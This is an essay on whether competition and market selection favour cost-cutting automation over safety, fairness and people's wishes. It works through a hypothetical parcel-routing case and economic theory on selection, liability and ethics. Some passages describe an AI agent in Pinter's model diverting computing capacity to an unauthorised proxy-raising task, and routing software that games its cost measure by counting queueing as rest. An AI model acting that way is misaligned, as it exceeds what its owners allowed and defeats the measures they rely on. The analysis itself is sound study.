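# Market selection and automated systems: does competition reward efficiency at the expense of safety, fairness and human preferences?

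## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Market selection means that firms, products and practices that earn more grow and attract imitators, while others shrink or disappear. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used the idea in the early 1950s to explain why surviving firms look like profit-maximisers, and the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has since applied it to AI systems. Automated systems include software that sets prices, ranks posts, grades loan applications or plans deliveries. Many writers now fear that competition favours such systems when they cut costs or raise measured output, even if safety, fairness or people's wishes suffer. Others answer that buyers, courts, regulators and designers decide what competition rewards, so it can favour those values too.

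Two hypothetical parcel companies, Ash and Birch, serve the same city with the same vans and routing software. The software takes a list of addresses and delivery windows and searches for the cheapest set of routes. It has a setting for drivers' rest breaks, which Ash leaves on. Birch switches it off, and the software fills the freed time with more stops.

*Hours of Service Regulations in Road Freight Transport* (Goel and Vidal, 2014) gives a rough idea of how much Birch saves. Goel and Vidal ran a routing program on 56 benchmark problems in long-distance haulage, first with no limits on drivers' hours and then under the rules of several countries. Obeying the rules increased the total distance by between 1.6% (Canada) and 4.9% (the basic rules of the European Union, which they summarise as a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving and eleven hours of daily rest). The burden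 was greater than the added distance suggests, because the same European rules also raised the number of vehicles needed from 411 to 452 and made the schedules about 23% longer. Birch's advantage could be a good deal smaller, since the rules cover nightly rest as well as breaks, and a city round differs from a week on the motorway.

Competition can turn that advantage into a change in the city's software by three routes. First, Birch may undercut Ash and take its customers, so that the share of parcels planned without breaks rises even though neither company changes its own settings. This is slow. If the saving lets Birch grow 3% a year faster than Ash, Birch needs about 37 years to go from half of the market to three quarters. Second, Ash's manager may see Birch's prices and switch the breaks off too, which takes an afternoon and doesn't change market shares.

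On the third route, Ash tests variants of its software every month and keeps whichever has the lowest cost per parcel. One winning variant counts ten minutes of queueing at the depot as rest, although nobody at Ash decided anything about breaks. Competition plays a part here only by pressing Ash's owners to keep tuning the software to lower that cost. A researcher who looked only for bankruptcies or shifting market shares would miss both the imitation and the tuning.

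### The terms

*Efficiency* here means more measured output per unit of cost, as when Birch delivers more parcels per euro. Economists also use the term Pareto efficiency for a state in which no one can gain without someone else losing. A saving that leads to a cyclist being injured is not clearly a step towards that state. *Other values* are safety, fairness and human preferences, to the extent that the price or the measured output leaves them out. In the delivery case, they include the driver's alertness, whether the longest rounds always go to the drivers least able to refuse them, and any wish customers may have that nobody drive exhausted to deliver their parcels.

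An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the sale, such as a cyclist whom a drowsy driver hits. Fatigue plays a significant part in roughly 15 to 20% of commercial road crashes, according to Goel and Vidal. *Unobserved quality* is a feature that buyers care about but cannot check before, or even after, they buy. For example, a parcel looks the same whether or not the driver rested. The two problems need different remedies, because a trustworthy "rested driver" label would help customers who care about rest to act on it but would not protect the cyclist if customers don't care.

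A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its owner or user wants. Birch uses cost per parcel as a proxy for profit, but this can mislead the company: Goel and Vidal warn that plans which ignore the hours rules lead to unrealistic schedules and large delays. One gap therefore lies between the proxy and profit, and a second between profit and everyone else's interests. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of the first gap. In the model, an AI agent splits a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score" of no value to the owner. Market prices restrain the agent to some degree, because useful work becomes more profitable at the margin as it grows scarcer. Competition can therefore narrow the first gap without narrowing the second, since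 this mechanism gives the firm no reason to consider the cyclist's interests.

### Four claims in one

The worry about automated systems combines four claims, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. Competition selects for profit.
2. Automation makes the pursuit of profit faster or more exact.
3. Profit conflicts with safety, fairness or people's preferences.
4. Nothing outside the market corrects the conflict.

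The first depends on *selection pressure*, the size of the advantage in growth or survival that a trait gives in a particular market. Ash may survive for decades because it has a long contract or a patient owner, and where the advantage is small, luck will outweigh it. Experts disagree about the size even for a single rule. The United States tightened its rules on truckers' breaks and weekly rest in 2013. *New Research Adds to Hours of Service Mix* (Patton, 2013) compares Goel and Vidal's estimate of the added cost, less than 0.2%, with the economist Noël Perry's forecast of a 2 to 3% loss of productivity. The two measures aren't quite the same, but a carrier could easily absorb a cost of less than 0.2%, while a 2 to 3% loss of productivity might decide which carriers stay in business.

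Automation, the subject of the second claim, makes profit-seeking more exact, but it also makes compliance cheaper. European law lets a driver shorten some rests and lengthen some driving days each week, and when Goel and Vidal let their program use every such option, total distance fell by 1.7% compared with the basic rules. They warn that economic pressure can force carriers to use these allowances routinely, though lawmakers may have meant them for unexpected delays. Carriers can also use this kind of search to replan their routes when a rule tightens. Goel (2014), in *Hours of service regulations in the United States*, faults earlier cost estimates for overlooking this.

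Software can also leave out a value for reasons other than profit, such as computing time or gaps in the research behind it. Goel and Vidal's program needed 228 minutes on average to plan under the full European rules and 7 minutes with no rules. Goel (2018) observes in *Legal aspects in road transport optimization in Europe* that most academic work on vehicle routing dealt with load limits and delivery windows and paid little attention to legal requirements. A company that bought a program built on that research could end up with Birch's setting without anyone choosing it.

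On the third claim, the trucking figures support a conflict between cost and safety that is real and incomplete. Goel and Vidal estimated the accident risk of each set of schedules with a fatigue calculator from the British Health and Safety Executive, taking the basic European rules as 1.00:

| Rules | Extra distance | Vehicles | Relative accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, basic | 4.9% | 452 | 1.00 |
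| EU, all options used | 3.1% | 440 | 1.03 |
| US, from 2013 | 2.9% | 437 | 1.03 |
| US, before 2013 | 2.1% | 432 | 1.04 |
| Canada | 1.6% | 430 | 1.06 |
| Australia, standard | 4.0% | 444 | 1.08 |
| Australia, accredited carriers | 2.2% | 432 | 1.10 |

Outside Australia, cheaper rules carry a higher risk. The standard Australian rules, however, are both more expensive and riskier than the European rules with all options used, so a country could reduce both cost and risk by switching from the Australian rules to the European ones. The risk figures are calculations, not crash counts, and the table has none for driving with no rules at all, which is Birch's case.

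Whether *profit* conflicts with safety also depends on who pays for crashes. Goel estimated the monetary value of the safety gained from a shorter driving day and found it to be of the same order of magnitude as the added operating cost. A carrier that paid the full cost of its crashes might therefore find the shorter and longer days about equally profitable. A carrier that pays for few of its crashes has a clear financial reason to choose the longer day, which is worse for other road users.

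Taken literally, the fourth claim is false for Birch, since the law requires the breaks. The more important question is how much of the harm the law prevents. SWOV's *Driving hours and rest time / hours of service regulations for commercial drivers*, a review of the research, reports that enforcement is weak in many countries, that violations are common in Europe and the United States, and that there is no direct European evidence that the rules have reduced driving times, fatigue or accidents. Better monitoring does seem to improve compliance and safety.

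For AI, corrections from outside the market are newer and less certain. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a design choice and because developers, deployers and users share responsibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, compulsory insurance, in which the state would require the most advanced AI firms to buy cover and insurers would then insist on minimum precautions. Because the state would impose the requirement but insurers would enforce the precautions day to day, the fourth claim's distinction between correction from outside the market and from inside it is less clear than it looks.

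### "Sometimes" and "systematically"

A single well-documented case is enough to show that competition sometimes rewards harmful automation, and few people would dispute that it does. Showing that this happens systematically requires evidence that, across markets of some stated kind, harm tends to be greater where there is more competition or more automation, even after counting the exceptions.

Writers assert different versions of the claim. Bengio and colleagues say only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, makes the much stronger claim that the industry's incentives "systematically enable" those risks, on the ground that a firm has lower expenses if it pushes environmental costs onto others. That argument shows that firms have an incentive to do so, but not how large the incentive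 is or how often something outside the market removes it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race among developers or states that raises the risk of their releasing unsafe systems. This definition is useful for sorting risks, but because it already includes the harm, it can't count as evidence that races have this effect.

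### Would a monopolist do the same?

Suppose that Ash and Birch merge, with the same software, laws and customers. The merged company still saves money by ignoring breaks, and the cyclist is still no party to the sale. If it also switches the breaks off, the cause of the harm was that the company doesn't have to pay for it, not competition. To test whether competition is to blame, we can therefore remove the rival, keep everything else the same, and see whether the harm falls.

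There are reasons to expect that it sometimes would. If the merged company's owner dislikes sending out tired drivers, they can give up some profit to avoid it, but Ash's owner can't if Birch's prices have left Ash with no profit. If both owners would rather keep the breaks and each drops them because the other has, they are in a *race to the bottom*. Similarly, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a monopolist has no such rival. However, drivers who can easily leave Birch for Ash have some bargaining power over Birch, and they lose it in the merger.

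The most direct formal comparison gives a result that many critics of competition won't expect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of a language model that sells access to several competing firms, each of which bears the cost of its own accidents. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The reason is that part of what one firm gains by lowering its accident costs comes out of its rivals' sales, and a joint owner would ignore that part. With $m$ firms whose products are substitutes to degree $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1), the model's formulas imply that the private gain from a cut in costs exceeds the joint gain by the factor

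$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma},$$

which is 4/3 for two firms and $\gamma = 0.5$.

This result gives competition only limited support. The joint benchmark covers spending on safety and access fees, but the firms still compete over how much to sell, so it is not a full monopoly. The supplier may spend too little on safety because bargaining denies it part of the value its safety work creates. Stronger competition can also lower total safety spending by reducing the profits that make it worthwhile. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Most important for the cyclist, the result depends on accidents costing the firm something. If that cost is zero in the model, neither the rivals nor the joint owner spends anything extra on safety.

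In Pinter's model, too, putting more firms' AI agents under one controller can raise or lower the harm. Unlike a lone agent, a controller that directs the agents of many firms takes account of its own effect on the whole economy. Diverting capacity lowers its firms' wage bill, which is a reason to divert more, but also exposes them all to a shared loss, which is a reason to divert less.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

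An economist can use a model to prove that the harm follows from stated assumptions and to find which of them the result depends on, as with the accident cost in Tsoy's case, but not to learn whether real firms meet those assumptions. Experiments give the cleanest test of cause, because researchers can add or remove a rival and keep everything else the same. They can also tune an AI system towards a commercial target and watch what changes. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) uses this approach to study whether optimising language models for market success can make them misaligned by accident. Such experiments bear on the second and third claims but much less on the fourth, since a laboratory audience cannot sue and a few rounds of a game cannot reproduce years of entry and bankruptcy. Field researchers observe real prices, crashes and regulators, so they can measure how large the conflict is and how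 much of it outside pressure removes. But firms that adopt a piece of software differ in other ways from firms that don't, so these researchers need a rule or a market that changed for some firms and not for others. Company records, such as internal messages and court filings, are the best evidence of motive. A memo in which Ash's manager writes that the breaks must go because Birch has dropped them would all but prove imitation in that one company. However, outsiders tend to see such memos only after a lawsuit or a leak, and firms that end up in court are not representative of the rest.

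## Economic theory: does competition select the firms that maximise profit?

Economists debated the first of the four claims, that competition selects for profit, long before anyone applied it to software. The standard textbooks of the 1940s assumed that every firm chooses the output and workforce that maximise its profit, and critics objected that no manager knows enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) agreed with the critics that managers lack this knowledge, but still largely accepted the textbooks' view of markets.

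His doubts about managers start from uncertainty. Each plan a manager could adopt has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but also a greater risk of a large loss. Nobody can say which of the two "maximises profit" without first deciding how much risk to bear.

Markets can still produce orderly results that nobody planned. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving later. If the stations were on another road, the cars still moving would be there instead, although no driver had changed course.

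He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he doesn't adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the industry's average use of labour falls anyway. Ash's monthly software tests fit this pattern, because they shortened the drivers' rest without anyone choosing to do so.

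In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making positive profits, which requires only that it do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Competition can also select only among practices that firms have tried. And luck can produce long winning records. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A careless company that has prospered for a decade is therefore weak evidence that carelessness is profitable, unless we know how many careless companies started out.

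### Friedman's stronger version

Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that a business whose behaviour is consistent with informed profit-maximising will prosper and gain the means to expand, while any other will lose resources and can survive only with money from outside. He concluded that economists may assume profit maximisation because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival".

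Friedman's claim that surviving firms are close to the best possible is stronger than Alchian's claim that they are better than their rivals, so it needs a further argument. Blume and Easley's survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), quotes an attempt at one by the economist Stephen Enke. He argued in 1951 that, except in isolated monopolies, active competition would in the long run leave only firms that had optimised "almost or completely", through skill or luck.

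*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) shows conditions under which Friedman and Enke would be right. In its model, firms enter an industry one at a time, each with a randomly drawn output that never changes. A firm leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. Every new firm has some chance of combining the best technology and the most favourable demand with the output that maximises its profit. Given enough time, such firms arrive, and their sales push prices down until no other firm can cover its costs. The survivors then look like profit-maximisers, although no firm in the model tries to make a profit.

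Luo's proof requires each firm to be tiny relative to the market, entry to be cheap and the process to run for a long time. A market with a few large sellers does not meet the first condition.

### Routines

Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that Alchian had not explained inheritance, meaning how successful decisions persist and spread. A firm that makes the right decision by chance gains little unless it repeats the decision, and rivals can hardly learn a policy that the successful firm itself can't identify. Winter also pointed out that weak competition puts little pressure on any firm.

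He and Richard Nelson offered a remedy in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They treat a firm as a bundle of routines, or settled ways of setting a price, replacing a machine or deciding how much to spend on research. Staff repeat the routines every year, so a profitable firm that reinvests its earnings spreads its routines over a growing share of the industry. In one of Nelson and Winter's models, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. One routine is then always the most profitable, and the firms that follow it take over.

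Nelson and Winter recognised that competition may not select the firms that maximise profit when prices aren't fixed, because how routines rank by profit can change with the state of the market. For example, a delivery company gains from having its drivers skip breaks when parcels are plentiful, because they make more stops. In a slump the drivers are already waiting for work, so skipping breaks gains the company nothing.

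A setting in routing software is an unusually pure routine because it runs the same way every day and a rival with the same program can copy it exactly. Exact copying removes much of the difficulty Winter raised about inheritance, but only for settings that rivals can see. Ash's trick of counting the depot queue as rest is hidden inside its own system, so Birch would have to find it independently.

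### Direction and speed

Suppose that an industry contains two routines. Firms with the careless one grow by 5% a period and start with 10% of the market, while firms with the careful one grow by 3% and start with the other 90%. If $s_t$ is the careless share after $t$ periods, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the growth rates of careless and careful firms, then

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)^{t}.$$

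The left-hand side starts at 1/9 and reaches 1 after $\ln 9/\ln(1.05/1.03)$, or about 114, periods. If a period is a year, the careless firms need more than a century to reach half of the market, and by then the careful firms have grown to about 29 times their original size. If the careless firms grow by 20% per period instead, they pass half of the market in the fifteenth period. If they grow by 3.2%, they need more than 1,100 periods.

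The careless routine gains ground in all three cases, so the direction of selection is the same and only the speed differs. Someone who shows that a harmful practice is more profitable has established the direction. To predict that the practice will take over, they also need the size of the advantage and a reason to think it will last, and over 114 years laws, customers and technology would all have time to reverse a gap of two percentage points. (Biologists keep similar accounts with the Price equation, which separates the change due to selection from changes within each member of the population.)

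Stronger selection isn't always better for the economy. In *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?*, Saint-Paul studies a market with delayed reactions, where firms differ in how much labour they use per unit of capital and more successful firms multiply faster. Stronger selection brings the mix of firms closer to the ideal at any given date, but it also tends to make the whole economy less stable.

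### Profit-maximisers can win without making the economy efficient

In the basic model of Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), firms that don't maximise profit disappear, but the economy may still not behave like the efficient one in textbooks.

Each firm in the model has a single owner and pays for its inputs with money it kept from its last sales. Nobody can borrow or lend. Owners foresee prices correctly, and a firm that doubles its inputs can double its output. A profit-maximising firm earns as much revenue from its budget as its technology allows. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns more per euro invested, its capital compounds faster, and the other firm's share of all capital shrinks towards zero.

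The argument that competition selects profit maximisers depends on owners being equally patient. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight an owner gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, owners reinvest exactly that fraction of their revenue. If a maximiser earns 10% a period but reinvests only 94% of its revenue, its capital grows by 3.4%. A less profitable firm that earns 8% and reinvests 97% grows by 4.8% and drives the maximiser out. An owner who wants to run a careful company can therefore sometimes outlast a careless rival by taking less money out of the business.

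Blume and Easley then make all the owners equally patient, to give the second claim its best chance, and show how it fails. One of their examples has two goods that people want to use together and two firms, each specialised in one of the goods. The process runs as follows:

1. The first firm has a little too much capital, so it makes too much of its good.
2. The price of that good falls sharply, because people want more of it only if they also get more of the other.
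3. The first firm makes a loss and has to shrink. The second firm makes a large profit and expands.
4. The second firm now makes too much, and the same thing happens in reverse.

When the two goods are poor enough substitutes, the swings never die out. In the example, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4, at which a 10% change in relative prices shifts the proportions people buy by only about 4%. Both firms maximise profit throughout, but the economy never settles on the right mix of goods, so its path is not Pareto efficient.

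A second example has four firms. Two are specialists, and the other two make more even mixtures of the goods. The mixed producers are wasteful, since the specialists together could produce more of both goods from the same inputs. But when the goods are very poor substitutes, the wasteful firms drive out both specialists, because the specialists' capital fluctuates more and larger fluctuations reduce compound growth. A firm whose capital grows by 60% and then falls by 50% ends with 80% of what it had, while a firm that gains 20% and then loses 10% ends with 108%, although the average of the two changes is 5% in both cases. If the specialists merged, the joint company could move capital between the two lines of production, and the wasteful firms would disappear.

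In Blume and Easley's analysis, banks and investors correct these problems if every investor has correct expectations, but then no selection takes place, because badly run firms never get any money. If investors disagree and financial markets don't let them trade on every possible outcome, investors with mistaken beliefs can grow richer and go on funding firms that don't maximise profit. Such funding is the "money from outside" that Friedman treated as an exception.

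These constructed examples show that efficient firms can lose, but they don't estimate how often this happens. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection process. Blume and Easley's cycles support his argument, because a model that simply assumed efficient firms and stable prices would leave them out.

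### How maximising profit can bankrupt a firm

Firms in Luo's model have no runs of bad luck, and their owners never take any money out. Once luck and dividends come in, the conclusion can turn round. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit as what a firm pays out: the expected sum of all its dividends, with later ones discounted. The firm's capital at time $t$ is

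$$Y(t)=y+X(t)-W(t),$$

where $y$ is the starting capital, $X(t)$ is everything earned so far and $W(t)$ is everything paid out. Earnings rise at an average rate $m$ but fluctuate around it with variance $s$. The firm goes bankrupt when $Y(t)$ reaches zero.

A euro kept in the firm helps it survive a run of losses. This protection is worth a lot when the firm is nearly broke and less as its reserves grow. At some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call $b^*$, one more euro in the firm is worth exactly as much as one more euro paid to the owners. An owner who maximises profit therefore pays out everything above $b^*$. With its capital capped at that level, the firm will eventually meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it, and Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time until this happens is finite.

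A less greedy firm can escape. If it pays out at a constant rate $w$ that is lower than $m$, its reserves tend to grow without limit, and the probability that it never fails is

$$1-e^{-2(m-w)y/s}.$$

For example, a firm might earn €10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of €20 million (so $s=400$). If it starts with €100 million and pays out €6 million a year, it has about an 86% chance of surviving forever, but that chance falls to zero if it pays out the full €10 million.

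Such a firm can still attract finance if firms differ in productivity, because a firm that is more productive than the least productive funded firm can pay investors the going rate and keep the surplus as a reserve. Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter in every period. The profit-maximisers eventually fail while some of the others survive indefinitely, so the proportion of profit-maximisers among surviving firms falls towards zero. Friedman's conclusion holds only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Any delay in copying, however short, restores Dutta and Radner's result, so it could apply even to software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

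The model gives reason to be cautious about using this theorem as a forecast.

A finite expected lifetime may be ten years or ten thousand. The result is about the number of firms rather than their sales, so a few large profit-maximisers could still dominate a market full of small survivors. Most important, the firms in the model compete for investors but not for customers, so a cautious company never loses business to a bolder one. Dutta and Radner mention takeovers, which might remove a manager who hoards cash, but don't model them.

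Financial caution is also different from safety. A large reserve protects the parcel company from bankruptcy, but it protects the cyclist only if the owner spends some of it on keeping drivers rested.

### Winning by hurting rivals more

A firm can also gain on its competitors by giving up profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour. The firm lowers its own chance of survival but lowers its rivals' chances by more.

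For example, two identical sellers have no costs and face a price equal to 12 minus their total output. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If the first seller raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, so the first earns 12 and the second earns 8. The first loses a quarter of its profit, while the second loses half. If the firm with the higher profit grows faster or lasts longer, competition favours the first seller, even though its spiteful choice reduced its own profit.

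The result depends on market power, because a seller's output must be large enough to move the price its rivals receive. Among thousands of small sellers, one that overproduced would reduce its own profit with almost no effect on the others. This is why Luo's condition that firms be tiny removes spite.

Spite can benefit the public, as in the example, where buyers pay half as much as before. But a company willing to lose money to weaken a rival may also skip breaks even when this lowers its own profit, if the extra deliveries lower the rival's profit more. Profit would then be a poor guide to which practices spread.

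### How strongly real markets select

Data on factories give some idea of how strong selection is, but most surveys record a factory's revenue and not its prices, so researchers have often had to measure productivity by revenue, which is misleading. Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves and sells them at €1.00 each, while another uses the same inputs to make 100 loaves and sells them at €1.10. Both take in €110 and look equally productive, although the first is more efficient and the second has customers who will pay more.

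In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Factories with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, so revenue figures hid part of their advantage. Efficiency and demand each affect survival, but earlier studies had mixed the two together and understated both effects. Selection thus works on profitability, and a less efficient factory can stay in business if buyers value what it sells. Demand may be strong because of quality, but also because of a convenient location or a familiar brand.

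Competition selects among firms, but not strictly. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Part of this gap reflects price differences and measurement error, and weak new firms keep arriving to replace those that fail. Even so, the gap would be smaller if the market quickly removed every firm with higher costs.

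The extra distance that Goel and Vidal found under the rules on drivers' hours is small compared with such a gap. Haulage isn't manufacturing, and its profit margins may be thin enough for a few per cent to matter, but a well-run carrier that rests its drivers could plausibly still have lower costs than a badly run one that doesn't.

### What this settles about the first claim

Competition does select for profit, in Alchian's modest sense. A practice that makes the firms that use it more profitable than their actual rivals will tend to spread, even if nobody intends it to, provided that the firms are otherwise similar in patience, funding and luck. For Birch, switching off the breaks is therefore an advantage as long as it raises profit.

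The stronger version, that only the most profitable firms survive, holds under conditions that few markets meet. Ash can stay in business with higher costs than Birch as long as it covers them, and a patient owner, loyal customers or a more efficient depot can each make up for the cost of rest. Anyone who argues that competition *forces* a company to adopt a harmful practice therefore needs to estimate what refusing would cost and compare that with the company's margin.

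However, these failures of selection don't especially protect careful firms. They can also allow wasteful, lucky, spiteful and badly informed companies to survive, and nothing in the models implies that these companies treat drivers or cyclists any better. The models don't establish whether the practice that raises profit is the harmful one, which depends on how far liability and reputation make a firm pay for the harm it does.

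## Economic theory: when profit agrees with safety and fairness, and when it does not

A firm that drops a safeguard saves money for certain and risks a harm that may never happen. Let $c$ be the saving, $\Delta p$ the added chance of harm, $H$ the size of the harm, and $s$ the *liability share*, the fraction of the harm that the firm ends up paying for through courts, fines, insurance or lost custom. Dropping the safeguard raises expected profit if

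$$c > s\,\Delta p\,H.$$

Suppose a cost cut saves a carrier 2 dollars a trip but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that does 1 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 10 dollars a trip, so society loses 8 dollars a trip overall. The carrier still gains whenever $s$, the share of the harm it pays for, is below 0.2.

If $s$ is 0.5, profit and safety conflict only over cuts that save between 5 and 10 dollars. The carrier won't make a cut that saves only 4 dollars, and a cut that saves 12 dollars is worth making even after counting the harm. The range of conflict shrinks as $s$ rises and disappears when $s$ reaches 1.

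Competition can change the terms of the inequality, even though the number of competitors is not one of them. In a race where the winner takes the whole market, for example, $c$ can be far larger than any saving in cost. Competition can also change how much profit an owner will give up to behave decently, an amount $m$ that is added to the right-hand side. With $s$ at 0.1, the carrier's expected bill is 1 dollar a trip, and an owner whose $m$ is 1.50 dollars keeps the safeguard even though dropping it would be more profitable. Economists who disagree about competition and ethics mostly disagree about how competition affects $s$ and $m$.

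### Costs and qualities that the price leaves out

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that liability generally matters less when the victims are customers than when they are bystanders, because customers, such as a carrier's passengers, can also take their business elsewhere. If a tired driver hits a cyclist who is not a customer, only courts, regulators and insurers can make the carrier bear its share of liability for the crash.

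How well customers can protect themselves depends on how well they can judge quality before they buy. George Akerlof's 1970 article on "lemons", or bad used cars, explains what may happen when they can't judge it at all. Suppose half the sellers offer a careful service that costs 13 dollars to provide and is worth 15 to the buyer. The other half offer a careless one that costs 8 and is worth 9. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 12 dollars. Careful sellers would lose at least a dollar on every sale, so they leave. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to 9 dollars or less. The market loses the 2 dollars of value that each careful sale would have created.

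A similar problem arises inside firms. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, a bonus for the measured task leads the employee to put all their effort into it. A fixed wage can work better if the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus, because they then have no reason to neglect the unmeasured tasks. For example, a bonus for test scores gives schoolteachers a reason to drop whatever the test leaves out.

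Software may make the problem worse. A dispatcher with a bonus for low costs still has habits, a conscience and a rough idea of what would embarrass the boss, while a routing program has only its objective and the constraints its designers wrote down. The fixed-wage remedy isn't available for software, because a program with no cost target has no other motive to plan good routes.

Software also searches more widely. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the cost measure, such as Ash's software counting the depot queue as rest. A dispatcher who compares ten plans a day has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across one on a given day. A program that compares a million plans will come across about ten, and if the flaw makes them look cheapest, it will pick one.

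Software makes many things easier to measure. An owner whose vans log every stop can make rest breaks a fixed constraint in the program and check each night that drivers took them. The danger is greatest for things that are still hard to record, such as whether a driver is alert after a 45-minute stop.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation can be profitable for a firm but wasteful for society, even when it causes no accidents and its quality is visible to buyers. A firm automates a task as soon as a machine is cheaper than a worker, and they call machines that are only slightly cheaper "so-so" technologies. Suppose an hour of telephone support costs a firm 20 dollars with a person and 19 with software. The firm saves 1 dollar by switching, but if the worker's next-best use of that hour is worth only 12 dollars, society spends 19 dollars to free 12 dollars' worth of labour.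 A firm can pay more for labour than it is worth elsewhere because governments tax employment more heavily than equipment, or because the old job paid more than the worker could earn in another. The argument fails where displaced workers quickly find jobs that are just as productive.

### Can a firm afford scruples?

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition reduces $m$. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but, as with most goods, buy less of it when they are poorer. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its price, which reduces its rivals' profits. The rivals will then give up less profit to avoid child labour. Some start hiring children too, and any with no profit to spare must do the same or close.

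Shleifer uses bribery to show which practices spread in this way. Some officials take bribes to let importers avoid a tariff. This lowers those importers' costs, which puts pressure on honest importers to bribe too, and neither side has a reason to call the police. Other officials demand a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit. These bribes raise costs, so competition between firms doesn't spread them, and the victims have a reason to complain. Such bribes may still become common where officials buy their posts, because only an official who expects to collect bribes can afford the price.

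Investors can exert the same pressure as customers. During the technology bubble around 2000, a company that inflated its reported earnings could raise money more cheaply and pay for acquisitions with overvalued shares. An established company with a lower share price risked a takeover. Shleifer uses these cases to illustrate a mechanism and doesn't estimate how much of the bad conduct competition caused.

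Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the step from fiercer competition to worse conduct. Their suppliers care about harm in proportion to the quantity they sell. Let $a$ be the level of care, $p$ the price, $k(a)$ the cost per unit and $W(a)$ the benefit to society per unit, to which the supplier gives the weight $\alpha$. Buyers may dislike care, and $\varphi(a)$ is the money value of that dislike (it falls as $a$ rises if they like care). Demand $D$ then depends on $\hat p = p+\varphi(a)$. In the simplest case, the supplier maximises

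$$\big[p-k(a)+\alpha W(a)\big]D(\hat p)=\big[\hat p-\varphi(a)-k(a)+\alpha W(a)\big]D(\hat p).$$

For any $\hat p$, the supplier does best with the $a$ that maximises $\alpha W(a)-\varphi(a)-k(a)$. Stronger competition changes $D$, which isn't in that expression, so the level of care stays the same. When customers switch more readily, a careful supplier loses more sales, but it loses less profit on each one because competition has reduced its margin, and the two effects cancel.

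Shleifer and his critics differ mainly over $\alpha$. Dewatripont and Tirole hold it fixed, while Shleifer's reasoning implies that it falls when the owner's income falls. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that their result can fail for a firm near break-even. Suppose rest breaks cost 10 cents a parcel and an owner values them at 15 cents. If rivals without breaks push the price down to their own costs, this owner would accept a loss of 10 cents on every parcel, but only until the money ran out. More competition may therefore leave a comfortably profitable carrier's conduct unchanged but force a struggling one to copy its least scrupulous rival. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather protect non-profits and highly ethical suppliers from such rivals than weaken competition policy for everyone.

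The cancellation also fails if prices are fixed. In some health systems, a regulator sets doctors' fees, so doctors can't attract patients by charging less. More competition then gives them more reason to provide what patients want, whether that is careful treatment or unwarranted sick notes.

### Reputation, fairness and customers who pay

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) asked why a seller would keep a promise of quality that no court enforces. They answered that customers pay more than the cost of the product, and a seller who cheats loses those future profits. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of $\pi$ a year while the firm keeps its safeguard. Without the safeguard, the firm earns $\pi+c$ a year for $n$ years, until the customer finds out and leaves. At an interest rate $r$, cheating pays if

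$$c>\frac{\pi}{(1+r)^n-1}.$$

At an interest rate of 10%, cheating that is discovered after one year pays only if the yearly saving is more than ten times the yearly profit. If discovery takes ten years, a yearly saving of 63% of the yearly profit is enough.

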